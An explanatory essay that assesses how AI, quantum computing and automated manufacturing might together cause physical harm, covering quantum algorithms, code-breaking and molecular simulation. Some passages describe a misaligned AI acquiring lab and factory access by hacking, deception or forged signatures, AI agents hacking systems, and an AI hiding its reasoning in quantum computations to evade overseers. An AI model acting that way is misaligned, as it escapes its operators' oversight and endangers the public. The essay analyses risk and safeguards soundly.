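# AI, Quantum Computing and Automated Manufacturing as a Hypothetical Route to Physical Harm

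## What the scenario claims

In this hypothetical scenario, artificial intelligence, quantum computing and automated manufacturing, which are at very different stages of maturity, together cause large-scale physical harm. An AI system uses a quantum computer to work out the design of something dangerous, and automated laboratories or factories make it with few people involved. Nobody has done this, and the quantum computers of 2026 are far too small and error-prone for this role. Interest in the scenario comes mostly from people who study existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a collapse from which humanity could not recover.

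The scenario has two forms. In the first, a state, a terrorist group or a reckless company misuses an AI system by giving it an aim, and the system does research that would otherwise take a large team of specialists. It runs calculations on a quantum computer over the internet, settles on a design and sends instructions to machines that carry out the production. People then deploy the result. In the second, the AI system acts against its operators' wishes. It has acquired a goal they did not intend, human interference stands in the way, and it gains access to the quantum computer and the production machines by hacking, deception or payment. The physical steps are much the same in both forms, but the forms differ in who wants the harm and therefore in who could prevent it.

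Writers on AI risk distinguish loss of control from misuse in roughly the same way. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) defines loss of control as AI disempowering humanity in pursuit of goals that humanity does not share, and its category of misuse includes incautious people as well as malicious ones. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, list "malicious use" and "rogue AIs" as separate sources of danger. Martin, in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, bases the distinction on whether human decisions are the main cause of the catastrophe. Nielsen, in *ASI existential risk reconsidering alignment as a goal*, thinks the distinction has distracted people. He argues that the fundamental danger is the power that superintelligent AI would confer, along with the lower barriers to making dangerous technology, and that people who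 find a rogue AI implausible have wrongly dismissed the whole risk for that reason. An objection to one form of the combined scenario may therefore not refute the other.

Simpler versions of the scenario already circulate in the press. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told AFP in Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech* that a future AI out of human control could use robots to make and spread pathogens. He added that such fears do not concern current systems, and that he thinks human misuse is the greater risk over the next year or two. His version does not include a quantum computer. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, dismisses the doomsday arguments as "sci-fi" in Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026), and suspects that AI companies like them because they help with recruitment. The same article describes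 a report by RAND, a US policy research organisation, whose researchers took an AI-assisted biological attack seriously but expected humans to oversee it and carry it out.

### AI agents and automated manufacturing

An AI agent is an AI system, today usually a language model with access to software tools, that takes a task and works out the intermediate steps. Unlike a chatbot that only answers questions, an agent can search, write and run programs, check the results and try again. The Straits Times' *How runaway AI agents could pose an existential threat to humanity* gives a criminal example recorded by the firm Check Point Research, in which an attacker set AI systems tasks against nine Mexican government agencies, left them to find the steps in between, and compromised some 400 million records. There is also a loose precedent for the other form. According to Prothom Alo, OpenAI technology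 operating outside human supervision hacked into Hugging Face, a repository of AI models.

Both cases took place on computer networks, where an agent's output does the damage directly. The combined scenario requires a physical product, so it also involves automated manufacturing, in which software directs machines that do most of the physical work. This ranges from 3D printers to factories that run for long stretches without staff. A 3D printer builds an object layer by layer from a digital file, but a person usually loads the material and removes the object. The counterpart in research is the self-driving laboratory, where software chooses an experiment, robots run it, and the results guide the next choice.

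In the scenario, laboratories would test and correct new designs, which seldom work the first time, and factories would produce known designs in quantity. Both depend on deliveries of materials and on maintenance, and a machine that can run overnight unattended may still need a technician.

RAND researchers concluded in 2025 that turning AI-generated knowledge into a working biological weapon would still take specialised expertise and the ability to translate instructions into physical laboratory work, The Straits Times reports. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), which deals with AI systems that do research, also attributes the distinctive danger to more than technical knowledge. It proposes safeguards that include limits on a system's freedom to buy and synthesise materials, human authorisation for high-risk experiments, and physical interlocks, which can stop a machine whatever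 its software commands. Each safeguard could break the chain from design to product if someone has put it in place.

### Qubits, superposition and error

An ordinary computer stores information in bits, each of which is either 0 or 1. A quantum computer uses qubits, physical objects such as single charged atoms or tiny superconducting circuits, which can hold a superposition of 0 and 1. Popular accounts often gloss this as "both at once". Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing researcher, traces most of the public confusion to that phrase in Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Quantum Computing So Hard to Explain?*, and gives the exact version. A superposition attaches a number called an amplitude to each possible outcome. The state of one qubit is

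α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, where |α|² + |β|² = 1.

The amplitudes α and β can be negative or complex. Measuring the qubit gives 0 with probability |α|² and 1 with probability |β|², and it destroys the superposition. Two qubits have four amplitudes, three have eight, and *n* have 2ⁿ, so fifty qubits have more than a thousand trillion. In general, describing each qubit separately does not fully describe such a state, and physicists then call the qubits entangled.

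A quantum computer can run a calculation on many candidate answers at once, but contrary to a common misconception, it cannot then simply read out the best one. Suppose a machine holds an equal superposition of a million candidate answers, one of which is right. It can run a calculation on all million in a single pass, but measurement returns one candidate at random, so the chance of getting the right one is one in a million, the same as guessing. Stephen Jordan, a Google researcher quoted in NIST's *Quantum Computing Explained*, likewise says that different computations can run in superposition, but the measurement at the end extracts only a little information about them.

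Interference makes qubits useful for computing. A standard operation on a qubit turns 0 into an equal superposition of 0 and 1, and measuring it then is like tossing a fair coin. Applying the same operation again without measuring returns the qubit to 0 with certainty, which a second coin toss could not do. Two contributions lead to the outcome 1, with amplitudes +½ and −½, and they cancel; the two contributions to the outcome 0 are both +½ and add up to 1. A quantum algorithm uses the same effect on a large scale, so that contributions to wrong answers cancel and contributions to the right one reinforce each other. The designer has to arrange this without knowing the right answer in advance.

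Researchers can get a speedup from a quantum computer only on problems with a suitable mathematical structure, and the size of the speedup varies enormously. A quadratic speedup cuts *N* steps to about the square root of *N*, so a million steps become a thousand. An exponential speedup turns a running time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem into one that grows only polynomially, for example as the square of the size. Aaronson notes that a quantum computer will often be slower and more expensive than an ordinary one on small problems. Several supposed speedups have also vanished when someone found an algorithm for ordinary computers that did as well.

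All this assumes that the qubits behave. A stray magnetic field, a little heat or a cosmic ray can act as an unwanted measurement and ruin the superposition. In its 2025 explainer, NIST put the best machines at hundreds of qubits and roughly one error in every thousand operations, against one in a quintillion for a classical computer. The remedy is error correction, which spreads the information of one logical qubit over many physical qubits and checks them repeatedly for signs of error. The extra qubits bring extra errors of their own. If the physical error rate *p* lies above a certain threshold, adding qubits makes matters worse; below the threshold *p*ₜₕ, the logical error rate falls roughly as

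(*p* / *p*ₜₕ)^((*d*+1)/2),

where *d*, the code distance, measures how much redundancy the code has. A fault-tolerant quantum computer is a machine in which this works well enough for long calculations.

Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026) report in *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold* that they stored a logical qubit at distances 3, 5 and 7 on Helios, a quantum computer built by Quantinuum. This took 13, 37 and 73 physical qubits, including the helper qubits that check for errors. The logical error rate fell from about 550 per million rounds of checking to 38 and then to 5. The last figure is based on three failures in 29,000 runs, so the true value could easily be 3 or 9. Robin Blume-Kohout of Sandia National Laboratories, who was not involved in the work, called it a significant milestone in Live Science's *'A new record in quantum error correction'*, which also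 notes that the paper has yet to pass peer review. However, Helios has only 98 physical qubits, and at distance 7 it stored one logical qubit without using it in a calculation.

### Schiffer's argument

Little scholarly work considers quantum computing and catastrophic AI risk together. *Implications of Quantum Computing for Artificial Intelligence alignment research* (2019) concluded that quantum computing would probably not matter to the research agendas of the time in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. It left open whether an advanced AI might one day be an ordinary program that uses a quantum computer for particular tasks, as the combined scenario assumes. *A Taxonomy of Data Risks in AI and Quantum Computing (QAI)* (2025) instead reviews the literature on data safety, covering privacy, unclear regulation and ageing cryptography.

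The nearest published statement of the scenario is *Quantum computers as an amplifier for existential risk* (Schiffer, 2022), a short paper from the philosophy faculty at LMU Munich. Schiffer considers what would follow if engineers built a fault-tolerant machine with more than 1,000 logical qubits, and he knows of no physical law that forbids one. Extrapolation from past progress gave him an even chance of such a machine in the 2040s, while some company roadmaps aimed for about 2030. He advises caution with both dates, but his argument would apply equally to a machine that arrived decades late.

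Schiffer first argues that the uses of a quantum computer that could bring sudden change are those with an exponential speedup, because these can make a hopeless calculation feasible. The best-known example is code-breaking. In 1994 Peter Shor found a quantum algorithm that factors large numbers efficiently, which threatens the encryption behind online banking, email and much else. Schiffer sets this example aside because he thinks code-breaking is unlikely to have much effect on humanity's survival. Researchers believe a quantum computer cannot break some other encryption methods, though switching to them costs money.

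Schiffer settles on quantum simulation, the use of a quantum computer to calculate how molecules or materials behave. The equations of quantum mechanics describe molecules very accurately, but the number of quantities to track grows exponentially with the size of the system, so ordinary computers soon have to approximate. A quantum computer is a quantum system too, and could in principle simulate another one efficiently. Researchers could then test many reactions and materials by calculation instead of by slow and expensive experiments. It is not yet known how far this advantage holds for molecules that matter in practice, so his argument is uncertain too.

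Drawing on estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, he argues that existential risk this century is already too high for humanity to survive in the long run, and that almost all of it comes from human technology. Learning to control that technology could take decades, he says, while quantum simulation would speed up research across chemistry and materials. In his view, the risk rises if technology accelerates but the ability to govern it does not.

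The argument is valid but limited, and little of it is specific to quantum computers. It would apply equally to anything that speeds up research in general, including AI. It also treats all research as speeding up equally, but the risk depends on whether dangerous applications gain more than protective ones.

Schiffer therefore adds two concrete scenarios, one of which concerns engineered pandemics. Some scientists alter pathogens to study how they might become more dangerous. Schiffer imagines that simulation could replace part of the laboratory work, so that more people would do this research. He calls this hypothetical, but thinks even a slight increase in such a large risk would matter. He also refers readers to an analysis of why engineering a pandemic is much harder than non-experts tend to think, and says he is a non-expert himself.

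The other scenario is about a misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from what people want. Schiffer observes that research in chemistry, pharmaceuticals and materials science depends on people doing laboratory work by hand. Today, an AI pursuing such research would have to pay or manipulate people to do this work. If calculation replaced much of it, the AI could do that part itself on quantum computers, through the kind of cloud access that companies already offer to small ones. It might then learn new physics and chemistry and so become more capable.

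Schiffer treats hands-on laboratory work as a present limit, and the quantum computer in his scenario eases that limit only by providing knowledge. Someone still has to make the simulated substance, test whether it behaves as calculated and produce enough of it to cause harm, and his 2022 scenario includes no machinery for these steps. The combined scenario fills that gap with automated manufacturing. This adds a requirement that his paper did not have, since robots would have to take over work that he describes people doing by hand.

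Schiffer acknowledges that quantum simulation might help researchers find vaccines, medicines, or catalysts that remove carbon dioxide from the air. It might also let them replace dangerous experiments with calculations, so that no live pathogen could escape. *Can Quantum Computation be used to mitigate existential risk?*, an online essay whose writer disclaims any expertise in quantum science, discusses similar benefits. Schiffer argues that risks should count for much more than benefits where extinction is at stake, because humanity would not get a second chance. This argument works against ordinary benefits such as cheaper materials, but not against the ones he lists, several of which would themselves reduce existential risk. A vaccine that stops a civilisation-ending pandemic should be weighed the same way as the research that might start one, and Schiffer does not estimate which effect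 would be larger.

Schiffer does not claim to have one either. He says that the long-term effects of quantum simulation are impossible to predict accurately, and that inflated expectations could end in a "quantum winter" of lost interest and funding. He closes by asking for research into the risk while controls are still feasible. The paper makes a reasonable case for paying attention, but it is weak evidence that the danger is real, because the important steps are possibilities that he cannot rule out.

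### The five premises

The combined scenario requires five premises to be true. Its probability is the probability of the first premise, times that of the second given the first, and so on. As an illustration, if each premise had a 50 per cent chance given the earlier ones, the scenario's probability would be about 3 per cent. This method can make almost any event look improbable if one divides it into enough steps and ignores that some steps make others more likely. For example, an AI system good enough to satisfy the first premise might also be good at correcting designs and running factories. The second premise differs from the others in that, if it is false, AI and automated production might still do great harm, but the quantum computer would have contributed nothing to it.

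1. **A capable AI system is put to harmful use.** This is true if an AI system can carry a long research project through, and if either its users or the system itself can get past the safeguards; it is false if the ability or the opportunity is missing.

2. **Only a quantum computer can give a result that the project needs.** This is true if a fault-tolerant machine solves a problem that matters to the design and that defeats every other method; it is false if an ordinary computer, an AI model or a laboratory experiment gives an answer that is good enough.

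3. **The result leads to a workable design.** This is true if the product behaves in the real world as the calculation predicts; it is false if the calculation leaves out something decisive that only long physical testing would reveal.

4. **Automated laboratories or factories can produce it with few people involved.** This is true if machines can obtain the materials, cope with faults and reach the necessary quantity without skilled help; it is false if the work still needs experienced hands, or if a supplier or operator notices and refuses.

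5. **Deployment outruns defences.** This is true if the harm spreads faster than people can detect and counter it; it is false if surveillance, medicine or other protection, perhaps with help from the same technologies, contains it in time.

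## What a quantum computer could add to an AI system: search, learning and code-breaking

Schiffer based his argument on chemistry, but much of the excitement about combining AI with quantum computers concerns other uses. A quantum computer might search through possibilities faster, train better AI models, or break the encryption that protects other people's data and machines. Any of these could make the second premise true, but only if the speedup remains after accounting for practical overhead and no ordinary computer can do the same job.

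### Grover's algorithm

Suppose a program has to find the one item in a long list of *N* items that passes some test, with no clue to where it is. An ordinary computer has to test the items one by one, which takes about *N*/2 tests on average. In 1996 the computer scientist Lov Grover published a quantum algorithm that needs only about √*N* tests.

The machine starts with an equal superposition of all *N* candidates, each with an amplitude of 1/√*N*, and then repeats a round of two steps. It first runs the test on the whole superposition, which flips the sign of the right candidate's amplitude and leaves the others alone. It then reflects every amplitude about the average, so that an amplitude below the average ends up the same distance above it. In the first round, the average is still close to 1/√*N* and the right candidate's amplitude is −1/√*N*, so the reflection raises it to about 3/√*N*.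 The next rounds each add roughly 2/√*N*, and after about (π/4)√*N* rounds nearly all the amplitude belongs to the right candidate. For a million candidates this takes 785 rounds, and a measurement then almost certainly gives the right answer. Mathematicians have proved that no quantum algorithm can do much better when the problem has no structure to exploit.

Whether such a speedup is worth having depends on how long each test takes. The figures that follow are arithmetic on assumed speeds, not measurements. Suppose one test takes 1 nanosecond on an ordinary processor and 1 millisecond on a quantum computer, which is a million times longer. Leaving small constant factors aside, the two machines tie when

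*N* × 10⁻⁹ seconds = √*N* × 10⁻³ seconds,

which gives √*N* = 10⁶ and *N* = 10¹². Both then take 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. The ordinary processor wins on smaller searches and the quantum computer on larger ones.

However, searches on ordinary computers are easy to divide. A million processors can each take a millionth of the list, which moves the tie to *N* = 10²⁴, where they and a single quantum computer would both need a billion seconds, or about 32 years. Dividing the work helps quantum computers less because the square root applies to each share separately, so a million of them finish only a thousand times sooner than one. Some searches would remain impractical. A design with 100 yes-or-no choices has 2¹⁰⁰ versions, and at a millisecond per test one quantum computer would take about 28,000 years to search them.

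The assumed millisecond may even be generous. Babbush, McClean and colleagues (2020), in *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage*, estimated that error correction would make a single elementary logic operation take about 170 microseconds on a superconducting machine, while an ordinary chip does the equivalent in under a nanosecond. Even if testing each candidate took only 100 such operations, the simplest case they could imagine, the quantum computer would have to run for 2.4 hours to match one processor core and 280 years to match a million. For simulated annealing, a common method of finding good solutions by making random changes and mostly keeping the improvements, it would need 320 days to match one core and 880,000 years to match a million.

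Much better hardware could change these figures. According to Babbush and colleagues, error correction that ran ten times faster would not be enough to make quadratic speedups practical, while a thousandfold improvement would make a real difference but probably needs a breakthrough. *Quantum algorithm for credit valuation adjustments* (2021), which deals with a calculation that banks make, reaches the same conclusion about early machines but is somewhat less pessimistic because its circuits are more efficient. In *The Compendium of Super-Quadratic Computational Quantum Advantages*, Kammerlander, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) still use the working assumption that a useful advantage will require more than a quadratic speedup. Babbush is also a co-author of the *Compendium*, so its support is not fully independent.

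Larger speedups would help much more. With a quartic speedup, which cuts *N* steps to the fourth root of *N*, the annealing calculation would take 4.9 hours instead of 880,000 years, but few problems are known to allow one.

Grover's algorithm has two further drawbacks for someone trying to design a dangerous product. The test has to be a calculation that the quantum computer can run in superposition, so the algorithm cannot speed up experiments on real samples. The algorithm also searches blindly, whereas an AI model that has learned which designs tend to work can ignore nearly all the others, just as a chess program does not examine every possible sequence of moves. The quantum computer would have to beat that model as well as an ordinary processor checking the whole list, and a quadratic speedup seems unlikely to be enough.

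### Quantum machine learning

Training an AI model is largely arithmetic on huge tables of numbers. In 2009 Aram Harrow, Avinatan Hassidim and Seth Lloyd found a quantum algorithm that solves certain systems of linear equations exponentially faster than any method then known for ordinary computers. According to *When Quantum Meets AI* (2026), this led to much optimism and a wave of quantum algorithms for machine learning in the early 2010s, but the algorithms shared an assumption about how the data would get into the quantum computer.

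Twenty qubits have about a million amplitudes, so they can in principle hold a table of a million numbers. A quantum algorithm might process that table in a few hundred steps, but if loading it takes one step per number, the advantage is lost. The proposed remedy is quantum random access memory (QRAM), which would supply the whole table in superposition. *Scalable Quantum Machine Learning* (2026) concludes that a rigorous case for practical advantage in this kind of algorithm must wait for efficient QRAM and for large, fast, fault-tolerant machines.

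Getting the answer out is just as difficult, because the solution is also a set of a million amplitudes and one measurement yields only 20 bits. To learn all the amplitudes, the user has to repeat the entire calculation at least about a million times. The method therefore suits questions with a short answer, such as an average, and is badly suited to training a large AI model, which requires billions of adjusted numbers as output. In 2019, *Implications of Quantum Computing for Artificial Intelligence alignment research* cited Aaronson's essay on these algorithms, subtitled "Read the Fine Print", for caveats that might make the exponential gains useless in practice.

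Some of the gains also came from the assumption about data. Measuring a quantum state picks an entry of the table with a probability proportional to the square of its size. Researchers assumed that an ordinary computer could pick entries in the same way and, for several learning problems, found ordinary algorithms that came surprisingly close to the quantum ones. *When Quantum Meets AI* describes one such case, principal component analysis, which is a standard technique for finding the main patterns in data. *Scalable Quantum Machine Learning* points out that these results reduce the quantum advantage from exponential to polynomial rather than eliminating it, and that in some cases the polynomial is large.

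Other researchers train a quantum circuit much like a neural network, by adjusting its settings a little at a time in whichever direction improves the result. In many circuits, the effect of a small adjustment shrinks exponentially as the number of qubits grows, until the randomness of measurement hides it. Researchers call this a barren plateau, because training has no slope to follow. *Matched but Not Better* (2026) notes that an ordinary computer can simulate many of the circuits that provably avoid barren plateaus, once it has some data from the quantum device. It also compared quantum and ordinary learning on six clinical datasets and found that the quantum models performed as well as the ordinary ones but no better.

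*Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* (2026) is the best evidence on the other side. It proves that a small quantum computer can sort massive ordinary datasets into categories, or reduce them to their main features, in cases where an ordinary computer would have to be exponentially larger to predict as well. The algorithm avoids the loading problem by taking in random samples one at a time, without storing the full dataset. Unlike most claims of quantum advantage, this result doesn't depend on unproven assumptions about which problems are hard for ordinary computers.

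The advantage is in the size of the machine, or roughly its memory. AI companies already have data centres that can store their training data, so needing less memory, even exponentially less, might not let them do anything new. A quantum computer would also have to take in every sample, which it would do slowly. Given the proof, it is unsafe to say that quantum computers will never be useful for learning, but the proof falls far short of showing that one could train a more capable AI agent.

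Kammerlander and colleagues list the problems for which they see good evidence of more than a quadratic speedup. Their chapters cover the mathematics behind code-breaking, optimisation, statistical inference, quantum simulation, linear algebra and topology, but none deals with machine learning as such. They also report that people who start from an important real-world problem and look for a quantum algorithm to solve it seldom succeed, because most such problems lack the necessary structure. An AI system with access to a quantum computer would face the same difficulty.

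### Faster methods and hidden states

Even if large speedups materialised, they might not change what AI researchers understand, Jaime Sevilla and Pablo Moreno argue in *Implications of Quantum Computing for Artificial Intelligence alignment research*. They say that work on a hard problem usually moves from a precise statement of it to solutions on paper, then slow programs and finally practical ones. Quantum computing has helped with problems that people had already stated precisely, but they knew of no case in which it had supplied the precise statement. They therefore treat it as a black box that runs known methods faster. It could produce a "compute overhang", a sudden surplus of computing power for existing methods, but would be unlikely to give new insight into how to build AI or make it safe.

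This argument is reassuring only when combined with the evidence that quantum computers probably do not speed up training. AI has advanced largely by running known methods on far more computing power, so a machine that only sped up the right calculations could matter enormously. Sevilla and Moreno themselves worried that extra speed might make crude methods practical and so lead to AI systems that are harder to understand.

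They were more concerned about oversight. Engineers can pause an ordinary program and examine a copy of its memory, but measuring a quantum computer's qubits destroys their superposition, and an unknown quantum state cannot be copied. Engineers could reconstruct the state from many identical runs, but the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of qubits. An AI system could therefore hide part of its work in a quantum calculation. It would also have a plausible excuse, because quantum computers normally use superposition, whereas an ordinary program that encrypts its notes for no obvious reason looks suspicious.

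This problem would be serious only if an AI system did much of its reasoning on quantum hardware, which the combined scenario does not require. Overseers could still read the quantum computer's inputs and outputs. Sevilla and Moreno, who label their article exploratory, add that a misaligned AI might find it easier to hide its plans with ordinary encryption. They also think a quantum computer could help the overseers if they had one and the AI did not.

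Futurium's *Quantum Event Horizon* predicts a much closer union of AI and quantum computing. Mauritz Kop, who writes about the governance of quantum technology, posted it on a discussion platform on the European Commission's website, so it expresses his view, not the Commission's. The version attached to the post is dated 10 June 2025. Kop expects AI agents to become "quantum-AI agents within 3 to 5 years", which means between mid-2028 and mid-2030, able to break today's encryption and run quantum simulations for financial forecasting. He gives no source or calculation for this period. He also says that "many experts", whom he does not name, believe artificial general intelligence will require quantum computing.

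An agent that rents time on a small quantum computer would already fulfil the forecast in a weak sense. The part about encryption is more demanding but not absurd, because some specialists also consider a code-breaking machine possible by about 2030. Kop's idea of a "hive mind" of agents that communicate through entanglement is less plausible, because physicists have proved that nobody can send a message by entanglement alone. Kop agrees with Sevilla and Moreno that quantum hardware would make an AI system harder to monitor, and he suggests an emergency switch that forces its quantum processor into an ordinary state. The switch sounds feasible, because stray noise constantly does the same thing to quantum computers, but it would leave the part of the agent that runs on ordinary computers working.

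### Shor's algorithm

Code-breaking avoids most of the obstacles that hamper search and learning. Public-key cryptography lets strangers communicate privately over the internet and anyone check who signed a file. It depends on calculations that are easy to do but very hard to reverse. The RSA system, for example, relies on the difficulty of recovering two large prime numbers from their product. The Korea Times' *Why the race is on to protect encryption* (2026) reports that breaking today's public-key systems would take thousands of years on conventional computers but hours on a sufficiently powerful quantum computer.

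Shor's algorithm does this by turning the problem into finding how often a certain sequence of numbers repeats, which interference can reveal. *Space-Efficient Quantum Algorithm for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms with Resource Estimation* (2026) explains that the algorithm also solves the discrete logarithm problem, which underlies most other public-key systems, including those that use elliptic curves. The speedup over the best known ordinary methods is so large that slow quantum operations hardly matter. Loading and readout cause little trouble either, since the input and the answer are each a number of a few hundred digits, and anyone can check the answer on a laptop. Encryption with a shared secret key is much safer, because the main quantum threat to it is Grover's algorithm, which a longer key can counter.

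The estimated number of qubits needed to run Shor's algorithm has fallen fast. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå calculated that breaking RSA with 2,048-bit keys, a common size, would take 20 million physical qubits and eight hours. In 2025 Gidney reduced the number of qubits to under a million. Elliptic-curve keys of 256 bits, which protect Bitcoin among other things, are easier to break. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) estimates that this would take fewer than half a million physical qubits. An earlier design for a machine that computes with light needed about 9 million. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) gives an even lower estimate.

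*Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) provides a partial check on the cryptocurrency paper's estimate. Its detailed circuit for the elliptic-curve calculation needs nearly the same resources, with about 1.5 per cent more qubits and 6.5 to 10 per cent fewer of the most demanding operations. This confirms the logical circuit but not the number of physical qubits, which also depends on how well error correction works. The estimates assume different hardware and error-correcting codes, so they do not form a single trend, and a machine with fewer qubits often needs more time. All of them are theoretical, and Google's Willow chip has only about 105 qubits, according to TechRadar's *Preparing for a post-quantum future*.

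The Korea Times reports that some experts see a significant chance of a code-breaking quantum computer between 2029 and 2031. The National Law Review's *Quantum Readiness Is a Boardroom Issue* cites Google's view that one could come as early as 2029, but says many experts expect it later in the 2030s.

### What code-breaking would add to the scenario

Breaking a code does not help anyone design a dangerous product, so it would satisfy the second premise only in a loose sense, by giving access to something else the project needs, such as another organisation's research. Intelligence agencies and criminals can copy encrypted files now and keep them until a quantum computer can decrypt them, a practice known as "harvest now, decrypt later". New encryption will not protect files they have already copied.

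Code-breaking could also give an AI system access to machines. A manufacturer signs each software update with a secret key, and its equipment checks the signature before installing the update. If a quantum computer revealed the key, an intruder could sign altered software and the equipment would accept it as genuine. Paoletto notes in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that cryptography helps to protect cars from hackers and to secure a city's electrical grid. The same kind of signature could protect a factory robot or a laboratory instrument. In the version of the scenario where an AI acts against its operators' wishes, a forged signature might give the AI control of production machines.

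An intruder who forged a signature would still need a way to deliver the software to the equipment and enough knowledge of the equipment to make it do something useful. Staff might notice the intrusion, and a physical interlock could still stop the equipment. Unlike stolen files, signatures are at risk only once the quantum computer exists. If equipment stops accepting the old signatures before then, forging them later will not get an intruder's software accepted.

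### The move to post-quantum encryption

The replacement is post-quantum cryptography, which runs on ordinary computers but relies on problems that researchers believe quantum computers cannot solve efficiently either. NIST, the US standards agency, published its first standards for it in August 2024. One, ML-KEM, lets two computers agree on a secret key, and two others, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, provide digital signatures.

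Web traffic has moved quickly to post-quantum encryption. Cloudflare, a company that handles a large share of that traffic, told The Korea Times that 73 per cent of human traffic on its network already uses it. This figure is weak evidence about progress on signatures or industrial equipment. A few companies can update browsers and web servers for almost everyone, but a factory may have hundreds of devices from suppliers who update them rarely or not at all. Dustin Moody, who leads NIST's work on the standards, said that past changes of this kind took 10 to 15 years.

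Governments have set deadlines for replacing encryption that a quantum computer could break. Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (2026) reports that NIST will discourage the old public-key methods after 2030 and disallow them under its standards after 2035. The most sensitive US federal systems must switch by the end of 2030 for agreeing on keys and by the end of 2031 for signatures. Biometric Update's *Anthropic's findings leave digital identity's post-quantum transition on track* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wants high-priority systems to switch by 2031 and the rest by 2035. If a code-breaking quantum computer appeared in 2029, even organisations on schedule to meet these deadlines could be exposed for a time. If it appeared in the late 2030s, the main targets would be equipment that had not been upgraded and old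 stolen files.

AI has also raised some doubt about the new methods themselves. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced that unreleased versions of its Claude model had found a quantum algorithm for attacking structured lattices, the mathematical grids on which ML-KEM and ML-DSA rely. It had already sent the results to the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of independent cryptographers. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the algorithm would be faster than earlier attacks only if the standards were scaled up in a particular way. At the sizes in use, it is vastly slower than attacks that are already impractical. Even the smallest versions would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations to attack this way.

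*Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) agrees that the results do not break lattice-based cryptography. Anthropic said the results lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, and CIRG expects somebody to improve the attack soon, though perhaps not in a way that threatens the standards. CIRG recommends continuing the switch, because a quantum computer could break the old systems with far less effort. It also recommends combining methods that rely on different mathematics. SLH-DSA, for example, does not use lattices.

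In this case the AI helped with the quantum computing, which is the reverse of the combined scenario, where the quantum computer helps the AI. The result suggests that AI systems might find uses for quantum computers that human researchers have missed, so the list of problems with a large speedup could grow. A single result with no practical application is weak evidence for that, but it is a reason not to treat the current list as final.

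AI may also weaken encryption without any quantum computer. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems in current use. Matishak and Martin's *Feds* (2026) reports that the three bodies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but that the NSA separately told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their switch. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* adds that the joint statement did not name the affected systems. Experts quoted in Geller's *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (2026) said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. Outsiders cannot judge unpublished discoveries, but if AI systems do find weaknesses that ordinary computers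 can exploit, intruders would not need to wait for a quantum computer, and AI agents have already broken into computer systems without one.

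## Simulating molecules and materials, and the hardware it needs

Quantum simulation could directly help someone design a physical product, because it calculates how matter behaves. Quantum search, machine learning and code-breaking would give little help, so simulation is the best case for the second premise. Researchers have tested that case mostly on one harmless molecule, the iron-molybdenum cofactor (FeMoco). This cluster of seven iron atoms, one molybdenum atom, nine sulphur atoms and one carbon atom sits inside nitrogenase, the enzyme that some bacteria use to turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia. Its electrons are unusually hard to describe, and since 2017 it has been a standard problem for comparing quantum algorithms in chemistry.

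### Why molecules are hard to calculate

A molecule's chemistry depends mainly on its electrons. Chemists describe where the electrons can be using orbitals, each of which can hold two electrons of opposite spin. The larger of the two usual FeMoco models has 76 orbitals, and so 152 places that are each full or empty and can each be represented by one qubit. An exact description needs an amplitude for every combination of full and empty places, or 2¹⁵² (about 5.7 × 10⁴⁵) amplitudes. Counting only the combinations with the model's 113 electrons and the right total spin still leaves about 4 × 10³⁵. No ordinary computer could store so many numbers. Kanasugi, Toshio and colleagues at Fujitsu (2026) note in *Enabling Chemically Accurate Quantum Phase Estimation in the Early Fault-Tolerant Regime* that exact calculations stop at roughly 20 electrons in 20 orbitals.

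Chemists therefore approximate. In most molecules, one arrangement of the electrons dominates. The coupled cluster method starts from that arrangement and adds corrections in which one, two, three or more electrons move to other orbitals together. The density matrix renormalisation group (DMRG) compresses the amplitudes into a chain of smaller tables, and larger tables preserve more of the entanglement. Both methods become exact with enough corrections or large enough tables, but the computation soon becomes impractical.

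The usual target is "chemical accuracy", an error of about 1 kilocalorie per mole, or 1.6 thousandths of a hartree, the unit of energy chemists use for single molecules. The target is strict because a reaction's speed depends exponentially on its energy barrier. At room temperature, an error of 1 kilocalorie per mole in the barrier changes the predicted speed by a factor of about five. FeMoco's total energy in the 76-orbital model is about −22,140 hartree, so chemical accuracy requires calculating it to within one part in 14 million.

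### Phase estimation and its starting state

The standard quantum algorithm for this task is phase estimation. After a time *t*, the amplitude of a state with energy *E* acquires a factor of e^(−i*Et*), in suitable units. This factor moves round a circle, faster for higher energies. Measuring the state directly doesn't reveal the factor, because the factor leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the algorithm detects it through interference with a helper qubit.

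The computer puts the helper into an equal superposition of 0 and 1, and lets the simulated molecule evolve only in the branch where the helper is 1. That branch acquires the factor and the other does not. When the computer recombines the branches, the probability of measuring the helper as 0 is

P(0) = (1 + cos *Et*) / 2.

Repeated measurements, including a variant that gives the sine instead of the cosine, reveal the angle *Et*. Kanasugi and colleagues use a version that doubles the time at each stage, and each doubling adds about one binary digit of precision to the energy. Ten doublings improve the precision about a thousandfold, but the last run takes about a thousand times as long as the first.

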